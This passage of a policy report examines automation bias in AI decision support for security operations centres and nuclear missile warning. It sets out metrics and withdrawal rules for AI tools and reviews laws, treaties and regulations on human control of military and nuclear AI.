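|---|---|---|
| AI correctly flagged the attack | 38 of 40 caught (95%) | 32 of 40 caught (80%) |
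| AI wrongly cleared the attack | 22 of 40 caught (55%) | 32 of 40 caught (80%) |

The AI's verdict helps when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong. Whether it helps overall depends on *s*, the share of attacks that the AI flags:

share caught with the AI = 0.95*s* + 0.55(1 − *s*)

Without the AI, analysts catch 80% of attacks. They catch the same share with it when *s*, the share of attacks the AI flags, is 62.5%. Testers can estimate *s* by running a varied set of attacks through the AI with no analysts involved. If it flags 80% of them, analysts who see its verdicts catch 87% of attacks. They would catch 92% if the software showed them its warnings but hid its "harmless" verdicts, provided they did not infer from a missing warning that the AI had found nothing harmful.

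After each planted alert, the software shows the analyst which piece of evidence revealed the correct answer. The monthly meeting covers each kind of failure separately because experience with one kind may not carry over to another.

Feedback may change behaviour without giving people an accurate sense of the tool's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback on their performance, but their trust did not change in line with the automation's reliability.

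The results should not affect anyone's pay or promotion. Each analyst sees only two wrongly cleared attacks a month with the verdict shown, so even after a year, an individual's score would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

**Withdrawal.** Managers should set the rule before they see any results. A reasonable version has two steps:

1. If analysts miss significantly more wrongly cleared attacks when they can see the verdict, over three months of results, the software stops showing them "harmless" verdicts.
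2. If the estimated share of attacks caught with the AI falls below the share caught without it, the SOC withdraws the tool until its developers have fixed it and testers have measured it again.

Three months of results like these would put the AI's benefit at 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13. A single month would be too noisy for either decision. A software update that changes the verdicts should restart the count. A severe attack that the AI repeatedly clears should trigger an immediate review, regardless of the averages.

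*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid can be worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. That warning is useful for tasks in which problems are common, but a simpler rule based on accuracy would not work in a SOC. Real threats are rare among the alerts there, so an AI that cleared every alert would easily pass while missing all of them.

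A missile-warning centre would need a different version because it could plant warnings only in offline drills and has too few crews to measure small differences. If six crews each did two drills in a month and caught every error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. The withdrawal rule should therefore depend on individual events. If the AI's assessment contradicts the direct sensor data and nobody can explain why, officers should stop using it and go back to the sensor feeds until engineers find the cause. Crews can do this only if they have kept practising without the AI.

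## What laws, policies and regulators require

Most rules on AI in weapons and nuclear plants require a person to stay in charge, and several mention automation bias, but almost none require evidence that the person catches the machine's errors. Without that requirement, a warning officer can comply while approving everything the software reports without checking it.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

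Nuclear states' promises of human control differ in how much of the decision to use nuclear weapons they cover. According to Shanahan, France, Britain and the United States promised in a 2022 working paper to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The paper didn't mention AI, but the word "informing" extends the promise to missile warnings and the advice a president receives.

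In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on narrower wording, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An AI could still filter the sensor data, write the threat assessment and recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the order. The 2022 wording might not prevent this either, since an officer who only forwards the AI's assessment is still "involved" in informing the decision.

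US law also concentrates on how a decision on nuclear use is carried out. The defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI in nuclear deterrence must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank. The requirement does not cover the information behind the decision.

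AI is handling more of that information. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. It is unclear from the statement whether any of this data is used for missile warning.

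The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demands human control and oversight of whole nuclear command systems, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution mentions automation bias only as something that affects "training data and algorithmic design". It does not address automation bias in the people who use the finished system or call for testing those users.

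The resolution isn't binding, and according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, all the nuclear-weapon states it is aimed at either opposed it or abstained. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, with the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. France and Britain voted against the text even though it took note of their own promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so the votes against it don't show that the opponents want machines in control.

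According to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI's links to nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference where the parties made this call, according to an Associated Press story published by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

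Britain's latest proposal is broader than the others but less specific. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, one of which is that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This comes closer than most of the other texts to requiring that people catch errors. But the announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons or automation bias, and the UK's AI Security Institute hasn't yet published the standards that would spell out what the guardrail requires.

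### Rules for weapons

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, written by a group of government experts. Under the draft, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", test weapons in realistic simulations, and train the operators.

The May 2025 draft, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, was slightly stronger. Under it, states would "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias, but by December the text no longer included "detect". A military could claim to have mitigated automation bias by giving operators a lecture, but to detect it, the military has to observe what they do when the machine is wrong.

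The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon is a bigger limitation. It covers only weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A Patriot battery might qualify in automatic mode but would not in semi-automatic mode, where a person orders each engagement. The definition would also exclude a targeting aid like Maven or an AI that assesses missile warnings. Automation bias is most likely to matter in these excluded systems, where a person's approval is the safeguard.

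The talks continued through 2026. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias. But in November, countries agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Newsday, 2026). The talks work by consensus, so any country can block binding rules. Turkey's delegate said that the text's references to human judgement and control created no new legal standards, according to a United Nations transcript.

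The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it fits the problem better. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under the provision that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not binding, and a state can follow this provision without checking whether the training worked. Shanahan writes that an early draft included a promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention them.

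The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. But it does not apply to software that only advises, and it excludes cyber capabilities.

The international texts that mention automation bias do not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice from automated systems. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. This may help explain the gap. A military that measured only how often its officers followed wrong advice could improve its score by teaching them to distrust every warning.

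### Civilian rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest binding rule on automation bias. Companies that supply high-risk AI must design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The Act also requires testing of the system, but it doesn't require testing whether overseers catch the system's errors. Skitka's experiment with briefings suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

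The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, such as missile warning. It does cover AI safety components in the supply of electricity, so it could apply to some systems in nuclear plants. Under the Act's introductory notes, tools meant solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so Article 14 would not apply to most software in a SOC. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

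Nuclear regulators come closest to requiring evidence of how people perform. Under the NRC's NUREG-0711, described earlier, crews have to handle simulated failures, and the company has to set the pass mark in advance. An NRC reviewer could ask for a scenario in which an AI gives the crew a wrong diagnosis. But NUREG-0711 is guidance rather than law, and it dates from 2012, long before anyone proposed putting language models in control rooms. It also covers only the control rooms that companies design, not the AI tools that a regulator's staff might use to review those designs.

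| Text | Does it require a human decision? | Does it name automation bias? | Does it require evidence that people catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | Human control of informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No | No |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes, on nuclear use | No | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | Yes, to carry out a president's decision | No | No |
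| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Only in training data and design | No |
| Draft on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate" control, not approval of each attack | Yes | No, only realistic tests of the weapon |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Informed judgement by trained users | Yes | No |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate levels" of judgement | No | Realistic tests, but no standard for catching errors |
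| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight, with the power to override | Yes | No |
| NUREG-0711, 2012 | Assumes a licensed crew | Not as a separate requirement | Partly, through simulated failures |
| British proposal, 2026 | Human control of all AI | No | Not yet |

### No known process for judging proposals

These gaps would matter less if the US government had a detailed internal process for deciding where AI may enter NC3. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held an unclassified workshop for 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to extend AI in NC3, and no agreed US guidance for comparing AI with other ways of getting the same benefit. Four of the five major nuclear states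 had promised human control, but there was no agreement on what that meant in practice.

The report's introduction states that no government guidance exists, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The Pentagon already had general guidance on testing AI-enabled systems, and a classified process for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could exist without the participants knowing about it. The finding is also almost two years old. Still, some participants worked in the executive branch and Congress, and the fact that they didn't know of such a process suggests that, if there was one, it was not widely known.

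The participants also reported that AI was already in use, mainly in early warning and signals processing. This seems to conflict with Shanahan, who wrote later in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. They may be using different definitions. The workshop report includes "classic AI", meaning software that follows programmed rules, and gives the example of combining data from several command centres for early warning.

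The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the Pentagon and other agencies write a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear systems, including tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. These tests would supply the evidence about operators that most current rules lack. The memo does not set a pass mark, which would be the hardest part to agree on.

### Whether to use AI in nuclear decision support

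Hardly anyone in this debate wants AI to order a launch, but participants disagree about whether it should assess warnings or suggest options to the people who might order one.

One option is a moratorium on opaque models, whose reasoning users can't inspect. The workshop participants concluded that AI was riskiest when the stakes were high, real data was scarce and human oversight was difficult. Missile warning fits this description well. Developers would have to train and test a model largely on simulations because nobody has sensor data from a real large-scale nuclear attack, and an officer would have only minutes to question its output. Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions, though he wants precaution rather than a general halt to AI.

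A moratorium might also have few drawbacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, much of the US system is too old to run modern AI, and leaders could gain decision time in other ways. Waiting would give governments time to develop tests before military staff came to depend on the models.

Rival states would struggle to verify a moratorium on opaque models in warning systems, because they can't inspect each other's software. A moratorium also wouldn't remove the danger of false warnings, since the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from conventional computers. If an opaque model were much better at recognising such faults, banning it would leave officers with a worse system.

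Herbert Lin, a researcher on cyber policy at Stanford University, argued in 2025 that each use of AI should be judged on its own benefits and drawbacks. A blanket rule would treat software used to predict when a part will wear out the same as software used to judge whether an attack is under way. A mechanic can inspect the part, and a wrong prediction usually does little harm. The workshop participants similarly regarded maintenance as low-risk, and were less worried about any output that people had time to check. A fair comparison would also include options without AI, such as a better radar or a change in launch doctrine.

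The main difficulty with approving uses of AI one at a time is that their risks may not be separate. Shanahan warns that errors could spread through connected systems. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and he says no simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Even if errors don't spread, uses that each seem safe enough to approve could together pose an unacceptable risk. If a government approves 20 uses, each with an independent 1% chance of distorting the picture during a crisis, there is an 18% chance that at least one will.

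Horowitz, Kahn and others favour adoption with trained users and tested systems. Militaries are already adopting decision-support systems, and officers who reject good advice can also cause disasters. Kahn and colleagues describe automation bias as mainly a problem of human factors and training that militaries can address. They see the West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice about half as often as young civilians, as a sign that military education can help. On this view, a ban would deprive officers of useful information because of a weakness that good preparation could reduce.

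This case is stronger for military decision support in general, their subject, than for nuclear warning. None of the cadets was a warning officer, and it is unclear whether training explains their better results. Training would have to cover every kind of failure a real system produces, because training with one kind did not protect Bahner and colleagues' students against another.

### The facts in dispute

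Much of this disagreement is about numbers that nobody has measured. An AI reduces the share of false alarms that officers believe if

(1 − e) × r + e × m < b

where e is the share of false alarms that the AI wrongly calls attacks, r is the share that officers believe when the AI is right, m is the share they believe when it is wrong, and b is the share they would believe without it.

Suppose officers would believe 2% of false alarms without AI. With it, they believe 0.5% when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong. Officers then believe fewer false alarms with the AI as long as it is wrong about fewer than roughly 5% of them. If training cuts the 30% to 15%, the AI can be wrong about 10% of false alarms and still help.

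Each position depends on different parts of this calculation:

- Supporters of a moratorium doubt that anyone can estimate e in advance for an opaque model in a crisis unlike any before.
- Lin's approach requires usable estimates for each system, and assumes that errors in one do not greatly affect the others.
- Horowitz and Kahn's approach depends on training and testing to bring m down, and on m staying down through years in which the AI is nearly always right.

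The standard for an AI should also take into account how good officers already are without it, since none of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to a conference with the president. If officers without AI would believe only 0.1% of false alarms, the AI has much less room to help. Even if officers never made a mistake when the AI was right, and believed it 30% of the time when it was wrong, it could be wrong about no more than one false alarm in 300 before they believed more false alarms than they would without it. Testers would need about 900 simulated false alarms without an AI error to be 95% confident that it met that standard.

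The formula leaves out missed attacks, which an AI might reduce, and the time leaders have to decide. Supporters hope that faster analysis will give a president longer to think. Some workshop participants feared that AI would instead encourage everyone to decide faster, leaving less time overall. Militaries could test this by running the same crisis exercise with and without the AI and recording how long leaders spend on the decision.
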